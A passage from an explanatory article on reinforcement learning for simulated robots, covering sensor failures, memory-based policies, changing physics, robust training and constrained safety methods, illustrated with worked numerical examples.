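A body with many sensors almost never produces a complete observation at the two harder settings. Control can still be possible because readings often overlap, as the sine and cosine do, but an agent that relies on any one reading will regularly lose it.

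Real failures vary in length. *Towards Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Signal Control* (2019) models them with a two-state Markov process, in which a working sensor has a fixed chance of failing at each step and a failed one has a fixed chance of recovering. If those chances are 0.05 and 0.2, for example, a sensor is down 20 percent of the time and failures last five steps on average, but about one in nine lasts more than ten.

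In that study, faulty traffic sensors read zero, and controllers trained with these failures could become quite robust to them. The controller's input included the maximum over a group of values, and failures did significantly more damage when they occurred after the maximum was calculated than before. This is probably because a zero from one sensor doesn't change the maximum if another sensor reports a higher value.

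### What the sweeps found

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues tested Gaussian noise on actions and on observations, with standard deviations of 0, 0.1, 0.3, 1.0, 1.3, 2.0 and 2.3. For stuck and dropped sensors, they tested failure probabilities from 0 to 0.7 and durations of up to 50 steps. At the most extreme setting, a sensor works only about 3 percent of the time. They published the results as plots.

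The agents still came close to their best performance at a noise level of 0.1, or when sensors failed for one step with a probability of 0.01. D4PG struggled when observation noise reached 1.0, and when sensors stuck or dropped out for ten steps with a probability of 0.1. It was less sensitive to action noise, except on the humanoid.

Noisy actions do less harm than noisy observations, possibly because random pushes partly cancel. A steady push changes a body's velocity in proportion to the number of steps n, while the combined effect of independent random pushes grows only with √n. Observation noise also becomes action noise once the policy responds to it, and the policy may amplify it. If a controller pushes with five times the measured tilt, a measurement error of 0.1 becomes an action error of 0.5. Unstable bodies are especially vulnerable to this because they need strong corrections.

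Dummy inputs did little harm on the cart-pole, walker and quadruped, even when the cart-pole agent received 100 of them alongside its five real inputs.

Each dummy is a random number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the same distribution as the observation noise at the level where D4PG struggled. The suite appends the dummies to the observation, which leaves the true readings intact, so the network can learn to ignore the dummies. Observation noise is instead added to the readings themselves, and no network can separate signal from noise in a single step. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe the dummies as effectively injecting noise and conclude that the agents learn to deal with it, but that conclusion applies only to noise in separate inputs.

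### Stuck sensors against dropped ones

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues also conclude that stuck sensors are less of a problem than dropped ones "in small doses", even though the underlying information is the same. They support this comparison only with plots and do not report a statistical test. A simple calculation shows when the claim should hold.

A stuck sensor and a dropped-out sensor give an agent with memory much the same information, because the agent can recall the last good reading, which is the value a stuck sensor would keep showing. An agent without memory sees that old value when the sensor sticks, but only a zero when it drops out. In a five-step failure, the stuck value is one to five steps old, three on average. The baseline agents coped well when their whole observation was three steps late, so they should also cope with a few readings of that age.

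Which value is closer to the truth depends on how quickly the quantity changes. Suppose a reading varies around zero with variance v, and ρₖ is its correlation with its own value k steps earlier. The expected squared errors after k steps are

- stuck sensor: 2v(1 − ρₖ)
- dropped sensor: v

so the stuck value is better when ρₖ is above ½. For a joint that swings back and forth like a sine wave, that is true during the first sixth of each cycle and again during the last sixth. Halfway through the cycle, the stuck value has the wrong sign, and its expected squared error is four times that of a zero. For readings that stay far from zero, such as the height of an upright torso, the old value remains the better one for much longer.

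The claim is therefore plausible for short failures and agents without memory, the case Dulac-Arnold and colleagues describe. For long failures, the order could reverse. A network might also learn to recognise an exact zero as a sign of failure, but a plausible old value gives no such sign.

### Frame stacking and recurrent policies

When a single observation is not enough, *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* (2026) recommends either stacking a short history of observations and actions or using a recurrent policy. With frame stacking, the agent joins its last k observations and the actions between them into one long list, which it gives to an ordinary network. The Atari-playing agent DQN used a stack of four frames.

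Stacking four observations and three actions gives the walker 4 × 18 + 3 × 6 = 90 inputs. This is enough to estimate velocities from positions, but during a five-step sensor failure, all four of that sensor's readings in the stack can be zero. The stack must hold six observations to always include the last good reading. For a 50-step failure, it must hold 51 observations, which with 50 actions makes 51 × 18 + 50 × 6 = 1,218 inputs.

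A recurrent policy instead compresses the past into a fixed-length list of numbers, h. One common design, the gated recurrent unit (GRU), works roughly as follows.

1. At the start of an episode, the network sets h₀ to zeros.
2. At each step, it combines the previous memory hₜ₋₁ with the new observation, and often the last action, to produce a candidate memory h̃ₜ.
3. It computes a gate gₜ, with a value between 0 and 1 for each entry, and updates the memory to hₜ = (1 − gₜ)hₜ₋₁ + gₜh̃ₜ.
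4. The policy chooses an action from hₜ.
5. In training, the algorithm works through stretches of consecutive steps and traces errors back through the earlier memories, so the network learns what to keep.

If a sensor drops out, a gate value near 0 preserves what the network stored before the failure. When the reading returns, a higher value lets the network update that memory. The network is not guaranteed to learn this behaviour or calculate a true belief state. *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics* warns that the history must contain informative measurements and that training must teach the policy to use them.

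How much history a policy needs depends on what is missing. In a standard set of memory tests, agents observe either only the positions or only the velocities of a simulated body's joints. An agent can estimate a velocity from two successive positions, but to recover a position it must sum velocities from a starting point it may not know, and the errors accumulate. *Real-Time Recurrent Learning using Trace Units in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) uses these tests to compare recurrent designs with about 24,000 recurrent parameters each. All the agents learn with the same algorithm, PPO, so the comparison isolates the type of memory.

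### Agents with and without memory

*Recurrent Deep Reinforcement Learning for Chemotherapy Control under Partial Observability* (2026) compares two recurrent agents with the memoryless algorithms TD3 and SAC on a simulated treatment task, with ten random seeds each. When the agents could observe the full state, the difference in final performance was limited. When they couldn't observe the number of normal cells and their observations were noisy, both recurrent agents did substantially better than the memoryless ones, whose results also varied widely from seed to seed. The experiment introduced the hidden variable and the noise together, so it can't show how much memory helps with each.

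*Temporal Attention for Adaptive Control of Euler-Lagrange Systems with Unobservable Memory* (2026) is less favourable to recurrence. It tests policies on mechanical systems whose behaviour depends on a hidden internal memory. A small and a large GRU both did worse than even the smallest memoryless network at every setting tested. The paper argues that a recurrent network loses information when it compresses the past, while a policy that sees a full window of past observations avoids this loss. But a memoryless network discards the past entirely, so compression alone can't explain why the GRUs did worse. Difficulty in training them is a more likely cause.

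Some recent robotics experiments measure the effect of missing input directly, but they do not isolate the role of memory. *From Pixels to Cooperation* (2025) set one agent's audio input to zero on half the steps of a multi-agent task. The success rate of a system with a recurrent model of its surroundings fell only from 91.4 to 85.2 percent. A version that combined its sensor streams in a simpler way fell to 30.9 percent, so the gap may come from how the systems combine their sensors rather than from memory.

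*Masked Generative Policy for Robotic Control* (2025) reports an average success rate of 54.0 percent for its best policy on a set of hard manipulation tasks. The rate fell to 48.4 percent when observations were missing with probability 0.35, and to 46.2 percent at 0.70. The policies compared differ in more than memory, so the results don't isolate its effect. *MEMBOT* (2025) proposes a memory-based encoder for robots with intermittent sensors. It cites earlier work in which recurrent policies beat both feedforward policies and classical filters, but describes thorough benchmarks of sensor loss as relatively sparse.

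The RWRL baselines can't settle this question because their policies were feedforward networks, with layers of 300, 300 and 200 units, and had no memory. These networks could exploit overlap between readings, ignore dummy inputs and learn cautious movements that tolerate errors, but they could not average noise over several steps, detect that a reading had stopped changing, or use its value from before a failure. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues suggest recurrent models as a remedy for sensor faults.

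The sweeps for observation noise and sensor failures therefore show how much these faults reduce the performance of agents without memory, and an agent with memory might lose much less. This objection applies less to the results for dummy inputs and action noise, because past observations add no useful information when the current one is complete and exact.

### Sensors that stay missing

A sensor can also be absent for a whole episode, so the agent has no earlier reading to remember. Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026) studied this case in *ADMISSABLE* with three simulated walking robots: a hopper with 11 sensor inputs, a walker with 17 and an ant with 105. In each training episode, they hid one input by setting it to zero and added flags showing which input was missing. With these flags, the agent can tell a true zero from a failed sensor, which it cannot do directly when the RWRL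 suite drops a sensor.

One group of agents trained with a randomly chosen input missing in each episode. For the other group, Stahlhofen and colleagues regularly measured the return with each input missing in turn, and then hid the most damaging ones more often. The probability of hiding an input was roughly proportional to one divided by that return. If the returns for three inputs were 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000, for example, their probabilities would be 57, 29 and 14 percent. The aim was to find the policy with the best worst case:

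max over policies π of the min over missing inputs u of v(π, u)

where v(π, u) is the expected return of policy π when input u is missing.

The second method gave a better worst case on all three robots, averaged over five runs. Its advantage was greatest on the ant, where agents trained with random missing inputs still failed badly without their most important input. Random selection hides each of the ant's 105 inputs in only about one episode in a hundred, so the agent gets little practice without any particular input. Stahlhofen and colleagues point out that an average over all the missing inputs might not reveal this weakness. The RWRL sweeps have the same limitation, because they apply one failure probability to every sensor and report the average return.

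## Physics that changes between episodes

Some of the quantities that determine how a machine moves have no sensor. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues give wear in motors and joints and buildup inside pipes as examples. As wear increases, the same action in the same observed state has a different effect. A task whose transition probabilities change over time is non-stationary. The RWRL suite creates non-stationarity by changing a physical parameter of the simulated body between episodes.

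### A changing parameter as a hidden state

Let φ be the parameter's current value, so that the next state follows

p(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ, φ).

To an agent that sees only sₜ, the rules of the task shift whenever φ does. Adding φ to the state removes the shift, because the pair (s, φ) follows

p(s′, φ′ | s, φ, a) = p(s′ | s, a, φ) q(φ′ | φ)

where q describes how the parameter changes. Within an episode φ′ simply equals φ, and between episodes q draws the next value. This combined rule stays the same for good, so the enlarged task is stationary. But the agent can't observe φ, which makes the task a POMDP.

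Because φ is constant within an episode, an agent with memory could infer it from the body's motion. An idealised hanging pole of length ℓ, with its weight at the tip, swings with a period of 2π√(ℓ/g). The period is 1.1 seconds for a 0.3-metre pole and 3.5 seconds for a 3-metre pole, so an agent could tell them apart by remembering a second or two of motion. None of the cart-pole's five readings measures the length by itself, so the D4PG and DMPO baselines, which have no memory, must use one policy for every pole.

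### Schedules for the changes

The user chooses which parameter to vary, its starting value and limits, the typical size of a change, and the number of episodes between changes. A schedule then determines the sequence of values.

| Schedule | How the parameter changes |
|---|---|
| Constant | It keeps its starting value |
| Uniform | It jumps to a random value in the range, whatever the last value was |
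| Random walk | It moves up or down by a random Gaussian step |
| Drift, up or down | It takes random steps in one direction and stays at the limit |
| Cyclic, up or down | It takes random steps in one direction and, at the limit, returns to the other end of the range |
| Saw wave | It climbs to the maximum by random steps, descends to the minimum, and climbs again |

The cyclic schedule represents equipment that wears out until someone restores it to new condition or replaces it. This suits joint damping better than limb length, since limbs do not grow with use. The reset also does not always restore the standard machine. On the widest schedule, the cart-pole's pole resets to 0.3 metres, although its standard length is 1.0 metre.

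Dulac-Arnold and colleagues point out that an algorithm can adapt to slow, consistent changes as they happen. In their main experiments, however, the physics changes quickly compared with how fast the agents learn. Each step of the cyclic schedule is a random positive number from a normal distribution. If the suite takes the absolute value of each draw, the average step is about 0.8 standard deviations, and a cart-pole cycle lasts about 13 episodes on the narrowest schedule and 18 on the widest. A run of 30,000 episodes then contains around 2,000 cycles of wear and repair. D4PG learns from a store of its last 2,000 episodes and DMPO from its last 1,000, so every batch of training data mixes poles from dozens of cycles. The cyclic schedule therefore probably affects these agents much as the uniform one does. With 100 episodes between changes, the longest interval in the published sweep, a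 cycle would take more than 1,300 episodes and the order of the changes would matter more.

The suite counts these intervals in whole episodes, so the physics never changes during an episode. It can simulate a robot that starts an episode with a stiff knee, but not one whose knee seizes mid-stride. A mid-stride fault is harder for an agent that estimates the physics during its first few steps and relies on that estimate afterwards, because the agent would have to notice that the estimate was out of date and regain control from whatever posture the fault had left it in.

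### Finished policies and agents in training

In one of two experiments on changed physics, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues trained D4PG on the nominal tasks and then tested the finished policy on altered bodies. For the cart-pole, they varied the pole's length, the pole's mass, the damping of its joint and the damping of the cart's slider. They also varied four parameters each for the walker and the quadruped, and three for the humanoid: joint damping, ground friction and head size. In many cases the policy failed completely, though the drop in performance depended greatly on which parameter they changed. They published these results as plots of task reward, which don't show whether the altered bodies violated any safety limits.

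This kind of failure occurs because shorter poles fall faster. A 0.3-metre pole falls about 1.8 times as fast as a one-metre pole, according to the tilt equation for an upright pole. A policy that has learned how hard and how early to push for one length will therefore mistime its corrections for the other.

The other experiment changed the physics during training. For each body, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues picked one parameter that they expected to change the best policy, and gave it a new value in every episode. They trained both D4PG and DMPO under the uniform schedule and the upward cyclic one, at four levels of difficulty.

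| Level | Cart-pole: pole length | Walker: thigh length | Quadruped: shin length | Humanoid: joint damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard value | 1.0 | 0.225 | 0.25 | 0.1 |
| 1 | 0.9–1.1 | 0.225–0.25 | 0.25–0.3 | 0.6–0.8 |
| 2 | 0.7–1.7 | 0.225–0.4 | 0.25–0.8 | 0.5–0.9 |
| 3 | 0.5–2.3 | 0.15–0.55 | 0.25–1.4 | 0.4–1.0 |
| 4 | 0.3–3.0 | 0.1–0.7 | 0.25–2.0 | 0.1–1.2 |

For the cart-pole, the standard deviation of the cyclic steps rises from 0.02 at level 1 to 0.1, 0.15 and 0.2 at the three higher levels. The paper's text also gives an example with lengths from 0.5 to 3.0 and a standard deviation of 0.05, which matches none of the four levels.

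Wider ranges slowed learning on all four bodies. One would expect this of agents without memory, because the same observation and action lead to different results in different episodes. This makes the critic's training data noisier and forces the policy to settle on movements that suit many bodies at once.

Neither experiment measures the effect of a typical change in physics. The ranges are wide (at level 4 the quadruped's shin can be eight times its standard length), and according to Google's announcement of the suite, its developers carefully defined the default perturbations to handicap the best learning algorithms.

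### What "easy" means for the humanoid

The humanoid's standard joint damping is 0.1, but the ranges for the first three levels start at 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4. Only level 4 includes the standard value, as its lower limit. Since damping resists a joint's motion in proportion to its speed, a humanoid at level 1 trains with six to eight times the standard resistance in every episode.

The first three ranges are all centered on 0.7 and get progressively wider, so "easy" means that the physics varies little, not that it is close to the nominal task. An agent at level 1 faces a fairly consistent body, but not the one used for its nominal score. If that agent scores badly, the cause may be the variation, the stiffer joints or both, and retention can't separate them. Training with the damping fixed at 0.7 would show how much the stiffness alone lowers the score. The constant schedule allows this, but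 the published sweep covered only the uniform and cyclic schedules.

The same problem affects the suite's combined challenge, whose Easy, Medium and Hard presets use the ranges of levels 1 to 3. The humanoid never has its standard joints in any of the three presets.

### Worst case, average or adaptation

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues discuss three ways of preparing an agent for uncertain physics. One is the robust MDP, which replaces the single transition function p with a set P of possible ones, the uncertainty set. The agent looks for the policy with the highest value of

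J(π) = min over p in P of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

which is the expected return under the worst physics in the set. To make this computable, researchers usually assume rectangularity, which means that the worst transition function for one state and action need not match the worst one for another. The critic can then take the minimum one step at a time:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ min over p in P of E[V(s′)]

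where V(s′) is the worst-case value of the next state. The price is excessive caution. Under rectangularity, the agent prepares for a pole that is half a metre long at one moment and two metres long at the next, which no real pole is. The early methods also needed a known model of the task. *Reinforcement Learning under Model Mismatch* (2017) developed robust versions of standard algorithms, such as Q-learning, that learn from samples instead.

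Domain randomization trains the agent on many versions of the physics and maximises the average return:

J(π) = average over φ of E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]

The average weights each value of φ by how often it occurs in training. The suite's uniform schedule is a form of domain randomization, so the agents in the second experiment were already trained with it.

In system identification, the policy determines what kind of body it is controlling and adjusts its behaviour to match. It might compare the motion it just observed with the motion that different values of φ would produce, choose the value that fits best, and use that estimate as an extra input. This approach needs memory, some time at the start of each episode, and movements that reveal the parameter. For instance, joint damping has no effect on a joint that isn't moving.

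The objectives can conflict. In an invented example, a robot has either normal or worn joints, with equal probability, and can learn one of two gaits.

| Gait | Return with normal joints | Return with worn joints | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 950 | 350 | 650 | 350 |
| Careful | 600 | 550 | 575 | 550 |

Domain randomization leads to the fast gait because its average is higher (650 versus 575), while the robust MDP leads to the careful gait because its worst case is higher (550 versus 350). If the robot knew the condition of its joints, it would walk fast on normal ones and carefully on worn ones, averaging 750. If it needs the first 50 of its 1,000 steps to find out, and earns nothing during them, it averages about 713. That is better than the average of either fixed gait, but its worst case is 523, slightly below the 550 of a robot that always walks carefully.

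The choice of gait also depends on which conditions the designer includes. Average training switches to the careful gait if worn joints make up more than 64 percent of the training episodes. The worst-case objective does not depend on how often a condition occurs, but it is sensitive to extremes. If the uncertainty set also includes nearly seized joints, with which the fast gait earns 60 and the careful one 50, worst-case training selects the fast gait. This gains 10 points in a situation that may never occur and loses 200 points on worn joints.

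### Robust training in 2019

Mankowitz, Levine and colleagues (2019), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, added the worst-case objective to MPO, the algorithm behind DMPO. Several of them later worked on the RWRL suite. Their method changes only the way the critic learns:

1. The agent acts in the nominal version of the task and stores its experience.
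2. For a stored state and action, the simulator provides the next state under each of three versions of the physics, for example with poles of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.7 metres.
3. The critic estimates the value of each next state. The robust agent learns from the lowest estimate, and a "soft-robust" variant learns from their average.
4. MPO improves the policy with this critic in the usual way.

The finished policies were tested on parameter values that had not appeared in training, such as poles of 1.2, 1.5 and 1.8 metres. The robust agent outperformed the ordinary one on all nine Control Suite tasks, with five runs each. The soft-robust agent beat the ordinary one on every task except the running cheetah, but did not outperform the robust agent on any. Tripling the ordinary agent's training on two simpler tasks, cart-pole balance and pendulum swing-up, did not close the gap.

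On the same two tasks, both robust variants clearly beat domain randomization over the same three versions of the physics. Mankowitz and colleagues attribute this to the variants' adversarial objectives. That explanation fits the robust agent but not the soft-robust one, which learns from an average just as domain randomization does. Part of the advantage may come from the training procedure, in which the critic compares several outcomes of the same state and action. The critic can easily make this comparison in a simulator but cannot make it on a single physical machine.

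The choice of test also favoured the robust agents. The nominal body always had the smallest value in the uncertainty set, and most of the tests used larger ones. Mankowitz and colleagues say they chose this setup to highlight robustness to growing changes. When they moved the cart-pole's nominal length closer to the test lengths, all the agents performed about equally well. On the pendulum, however, the robust agent kept a clear lead when the nominal value was the middle one.

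As in the invented example, the choice of uncertainty set affected performance. For cart-pole balance, Mankowitz and colleagues set the longest training pole to 1.5, 2.5 or 3.5 metres and tested the agents on poles of 2.0 to 2.3 metres. Performance was near its best when the longest training pole was close to the test lengths. It dropped at 3.5 metres but remained well above that of the ordinary agent. Guarding against too wide a range of changes can therefore reduce performance on the changes that do happen. *RRLS* (2024) supplies standard uncertainty sets for six control tasks so that these choices can be compared between studies.

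### Adding robustness after training

*Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Herremans, Anwar and Mercelis, 2026) describes a way to add robustness to a finished agent without training any network further, whereas an uncertainty set normally has to be ready before training begins. The agent must have learned both a policy and a model of the physics. Before each action, the method uses the model to simulate several plans. After every predicted step, it shifts the predicted state, within a fixed radius, in the direction that most reduces the critic's estimate of future return. The agent then takes the first action of the plan that does best under these shifts. The designer needs to know how far the predictions might be wrong, but not which physical parameter will change.

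Herremans and colleagues trained agents on two simple simulated bodies, a reaching arm and a one-legged hopper. They then changed the arm's damping and gear ratio, and the hopper's torso mass and ground friction. Their method reduced the loss of return in every case, including tests that changed two parameters together, with five training seeds per task and 20 test episodes per policy. Ordinary planning, without the shifts, often did not improve robustness, although it helped considerably on the arm.

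The method must avoid relying on the learned model where its predictions are poor, so it trains several models and cuts a simulated plan short where their predictions disagree too much. Without this safeguard, the arm did worse than with no planning at all. The radius also needs tuning. On the hopper, values from 0.045 to 0.075 worked well, but 0.12 reduced performance. Mankowitz and colleagues also found that too large a set reduced performance with the 3.5-metre pole.

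The method has no formal guarantee for plans longer than one step, because the trained critic estimates returns under the nominal physics, not the worst case. Herremans and colleagues argue that the same situations are often dangerous under both, such as when a hopper is about to fall. Planning before every action also takes time, so using the method to protect a physical machine against altered physics would introduce an action delay.

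## Safety constraints and the price of keeping them

The returns reported so far measure how well a body balances or walks, but not whether its movements could damage it. A walker that swings its knees at dangerous speed can earn the same return as one that moves gently. The RWRL suite's safety constraints make this difference measurable.

### Constraints, penalties and counts

The usual model for such limits is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP), an MDP with costs besides the reward. A cost function cₖ(s, a) gives the cost of action a in state s under limit k, for instance 1 if the cart is outside its permitted stretch of track and 0 otherwise. The agent looks for the policy π that solves

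maximise R(π) subject to Cₖ(π) ≤ Vₖ for k = 1, …, K

where R(π) is the expected return, Cₖ(π) is the expected cost over the episode for limit k, and Vₖ is the highest cost the designer will accept. The cost over an episode can be a total, a discounted sum or an average per step.

Constraints, penalties and counts are easily confused. A constraint rules out every policy whose cost exceeds Vₖ, whatever return it earns. A penalty reduces the reward for each violation, so a policy can still break the limit whenever the extra task reward outweighs the penalty. A count only records violations, and gives an agent no incentive to change its behaviour if its reward doesn't depend on the count.

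A CMDP constraint is still weaker than a constraint in the everyday sense. If Vₖ allows 100 violating steps in an episode of 1,000, a policy with 100 violating steps per episode is feasible. Because Cₖ is an average over episodes, a policy that has no violations in nine episodes out of ten and violates the limit on every step of the tenth is also feasible.

### The limits in the suite

| Body | Limits |
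|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Cart position on the track; cart acceleration; speed of the pole near upright |
| Walker | Joint angles; speed of the fastest joint; torso upright; direction in which the torso leans |
| Quadruped | Joint angles; speed of the fastest joint; torso upright; force on the feet |
| Humanoid | Joint angles; speed of the fastest joint; torso upright; force on the feet; force on the head and torso in a fall |

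The limit on the pole's speed is the least obvious. With θ for the pole's angle from upright and θ̇ for its speed of rotation, the condition is

|θ| > θ_L or θ̇ < θ̇_V

where θ_L and θ̇_V are constants. A pole far from upright may swing at any speed, but once it is within θ_L of upright it must turn more slowly than θ̇_V. (The formula has no absolute value around the speed, but a limit in only one direction would make little sense.)

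At each step, the suite checks whether the body meets each limit and by default adds the yes-or-no results to the agent's observation. The results do not show how far a limit was exceeded, so a foot that lands with ten times the permitted force counts the same as one that lands with slightly too much, although only the first might break a leg. They also do not show when the body is nearing a limit, because a result changes only once the limit has been crossed.

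The suite's safety coefficient scales all the limits together, from their base values at 1 to stricter ones as it falls.

### Agents that ignore the limits

Dulac-Arnold and colleagues first measured how often an agent breaks the limits when its reward does not depend on them. They tested safety coefficients of 1.0, 0.8, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 on all four main tasks and plotted the results. Violations became more frequent as the coefficient fell. The agent had no incentive to behave differently at a lower coefficient, so the sweep mostly measures the same behaviour against stricter limits.

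On the cart-pole, even with the base limits, violations were more frequent while the cart moved back and forth to swing the pole up. The agent receives little reward until the pole is upright, so the task reward favours a fast, violent swing, which the limits on the cart's position and acceleration restrict. Safety and task reward therefore conflict mainly at the start of the episode, and an average over all 1,000 steps understates the conflict.

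### Mixing safety into the reward

In a second experiment, Dulac-Arnold and colleagues replaced the task reward with a mixture:

r_m = (1 − α)r_b + αr_c

Here r_b is the ordinary task reward and r_c is the number of limits the body satisfies at that step. They fixed the safety coefficient at 0.5 and trained both D4PG and DMPO with α set to 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 1. Violations fell quickly as α rose, but so did the task return once safety had too much weight.

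A hypothetical example shows why α is hard to choose. Suppose the designer allows 100 violating steps per episode and the cart-pole agent can learn three policies. The fast policy swings the pole up violently, the careful one takes longer, and the idle one leaves the pole hanging. According to the suite's manual, the mixed reward is rescaled to between 0 and 1, so the example takes r_c as the fraction of the three limits that the cart-pole meets and assumes that each violating step breaks one limit.

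| Policy | Task return | Violating steps | Mixed return, α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 860 | 200 | 897 | 919 | 933 |
| Careful | 780 | 50 | 882 | 943 | 983 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | 500 | 800 | 1,000 |

With equal weights, the fast policy scores highest even though it breaks the limits on twice as many steps as the designer allows. Its 150 extra violations raise the task reward by 80 points and lower the safety reward by only 50, because the other two limits still hold at each of those steps. At α = 1, the best policy is to do nothing. The careful policy scores highest only when α is between about 0.62 and 0.98, and 0.8 is the only value the published sweep includes in that range.

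The designer can't calculate that range in advance because it depends on the returns of policies the agent has not learned yet. If the careful policy earned 700 instead of 780, the lower end would move from 0.62 to 0.76. The designer does know the limit of 100 steps, but the mixed reward doesn't include it.

### How a Lagrange multiplier responds

Lagrangian methods put that number back. They turn the constrained problem for a single limit V into

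min over λ ≥ 0 of max over π of R(π) − λ(C(π) − V)

where λ, the Lagrange multiplier, is the price of a violation in units of return. The agent trains on the reward r − λc, and the algorithm adjusts the price as it goes:

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − V))

with a small learning rate η. The price rises while the policy exceeds the limit and falls while the policy stays below it.

In the cart-pole example, let λ start at 0 and η be 0.001. The agent begins with the fast policy, which is 100 steps over the limit, so λ rises by 0.1 at each update. After six updates, λ is 0.6. The careful policy is then worth 780 − 0.6 × 50 = 750, against 740 for the fast one, so the agent switches to the careful policy. That policy is 50 steps below the limit, so λ falls by 0.05 at each update. After two updates, λ is back at 0.5 and the fast policy is ahead again, by 760 to 755.

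The agent then keeps alternating between one update with the fast policy and two with the careful one. On average it breaks the limits on exactly 100 steps and earns 807, more than the careful policy alone. But any saved policy is either the fast one, with twice the allowed violations, or the careful one, with half. Neural networks usually change more gradually, though swings in λ are a known problem. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues cite a 2020 method by Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel that damps these swings with techniques from control engineering.

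### Limits that no policy can meet

If every policy exceeds V, the update keeps raising λ. Eventually the penalty outweighs the task reward, and the agent stops doing the task without satisfying the constraint. Calian, Mankowitz and colleagues (2020) designed an algorithm for this situation in *Balancing Constraints and Rewards with Meta-Gradient D4PG*. They distinguish hard constraints, which a solution must respect, from soft constraints, where a violation is undesirable but not catastrophic. Soft constraints include energy targets and thresholds that a product manager has had to guess.

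Their algorithm, MetaL, learns how fast the price should change. It replaces the fixed learning rate η with η·eᶻ, where z is a number that the algorithm adjusts during training:

1. Compare the cost of recent episodes with the limit, and update λ at the current rate.
2. Train the actor and critic on the reward r − λc, using part of a batch of stored experience.
3. Measure the critic's prediction error on the rest of the batch, and change z in the direction that reduces this error.

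On cart-pole swing-up, Calian and colleagues set a limit of 0.115 on the average constraint cost. With a safety coefficient of 0.3, the agent could meet this limit, and MetaL slowed its changes to λ once the agent had met it. With a coefficient of 0.05, no policy could meet the limit. In that case RC-D4PG, a D4PG agent with an ordinary Lagrange multiplier, reduced violations more than MetaL did but earned a poor return. Under MetaL, z fell until λ barely changed, so the agent maximised its return under a nearly constant penalty whose size MetaL had found itself.

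The full comparison covered the four main tasks, safety coefficients from 0.05 to 0.3 and several cost limits, with eight random seeds and 20,000 episodes per run. In the table, overshoot is how far the average cost exceeds the limit, and penalised return is the return minus 1,000 times the overshoot.

| Algorithm | Return | Overshoot | Penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4PG, no constraint | 928 | 0.49 | 433 |
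| MetaL | 921 | 0.24 | 678 |
| RC-D4PG | 648 | 0.17 | 479 |
| Fixed penalty of 0.1 | 907 | 0.27 | 641 |
| Fixed penalty of 1 | 684 | 0.17 | 512 |
| Fixed penalty of 10 | 385 | 0.18 | 209 |
| Fixed penalty of 100 | 315 | 0.20 | 119 |

MetaL halved the overshoot of unconstrained D4PG and lost less than one percent of the return. Some of the remaining overshoot is unavoidable because the averages include tasks whose limits cannot be met. A fixed penalty of 0.1 did nearly as well, but it failed completely on the humanoid at the highest coefficient and the loosest limit, even though a solution existed there.

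Large penalties made the agents worse at the task without making them safer. With a penalty of 100, the overshoot was higher than with a penalty of 1, and the return was less than half. The critic's limited range may be one cause. In the RWRL baselines, the critic can represent only values between −150 and 150. If Calian and colleagues used the same range, two violations at a penalty of 100 would exceed it, and the critic could no longer represent the difference between a bad policy and a much worse one.

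MetaL's first place also depends on the weight of 1,000 in the penalised return. Above about 3,400, the fixed penalty of 1 would rank higher because it has less overshoot. The weight is for the machine's owner to choose. MetaL is a sensible method for saving energy, but an algorithm that settles for a stable penalty when it can't meet a limit is unsuitable where a violation could injure someone.

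### From nominal safety to changed physics

A policy that respects a limit on one body may break it on another, even if it still completes the task. Suppose the pole may turn no faster than 0.8 radians per second within 10 degrees of upright. If an idealised pole of length ℓ coasts to the top and just stops there, its speed at tilt θ is

θ̇ = 2√(g/ℓ) sin(θ/2)

where g is gravity. At 10 degrees this is 0.55 radians per second for a one-metre pole, which is within the limit, but 1.0 for a 0.3-metre pole, which isn't. Any pole shorter than about 0.47 metres breaks the limit in this manoeuvre. To stay within it, the cart would have to slow the pole first and then guide it up the last few degrees, which is a different policy.

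Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification*, tested whether trained agents have this problem. They trained a constrained version of D4PG on ten tasks until it met the limits on average, then changed the physics without further training. As the changes grew, the return fell and the overshoot rose on the cart-pole, the quadruped and the walker.

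Mankowitz and colleagues' remedy, R3C, extends the robust training from 2019, in which the critic evaluates each stored action under several versions of the physics. R3C has two critics, one that takes the lowest estimated return among three versions and one that takes the highest estimated cost. The worst-case cost also drives the multiplier, so λ can stay above zero even when the agent meets the limit on the nominal body. Two variants use the worst case for only one of these estimates, the cost in RC and the return in R.

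They tested these agents on six combinations of task and physical change: cart-pole swing-up with altered slider damping, joint damping or pole mass, quadruped walking with altered shins, and walker walking with altered thighs or torso. The safety constraint limited pole speed in the cart-pole task, joint angles in the quadruped task and joint speed in the walker task. The safety coefficient was always 0.3. The results are averages over physics that the agents had not trained on, with five seeds.

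| Agent | D4PG return | D4PG overshoot | DMPO return | DMPO overshoot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained, not robust | 673 | 0.18 | 599 | 0.19 |
| R (robust return) | 708 | 0.17 | 686 | 0.19 |
| RC (robust cost) | 684 | 0.11 | 674 | 0.12 |
| R3C (both) | 734 | 0.10 | 752 | 0.10 |

Making the return robust barely improved safety. The overshoot fell substantially only when the agents were pessimistic about the constraint cost, so a designer can't assume that a policy that keeps walking on altered legs will also keep its joints within their limits. R3C also earned the highest return, which suggests that safety and performance do not always conflict when the physics changes.

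With an average overshoot of 0.10, the agents still exceeded the limits. The tests were severe. On the walker with an altered torso, for example, the agents trained on torso lengths from 0.30 to 0.34 but were tested on lengths from 0.42 to 0.57. The cost limits were lenient. For the quadruped's joint angles, the limit was an average cost of 0.7, so a policy could leave the tightened range on 700 of 1,000 steps and still count as safe. On one of the walker tasks, by contrast, the robust agents stayed far below the permitted cost, which Mankowitz and colleagues take as a sign that they were too cautious.

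### Pessimism from a single environment

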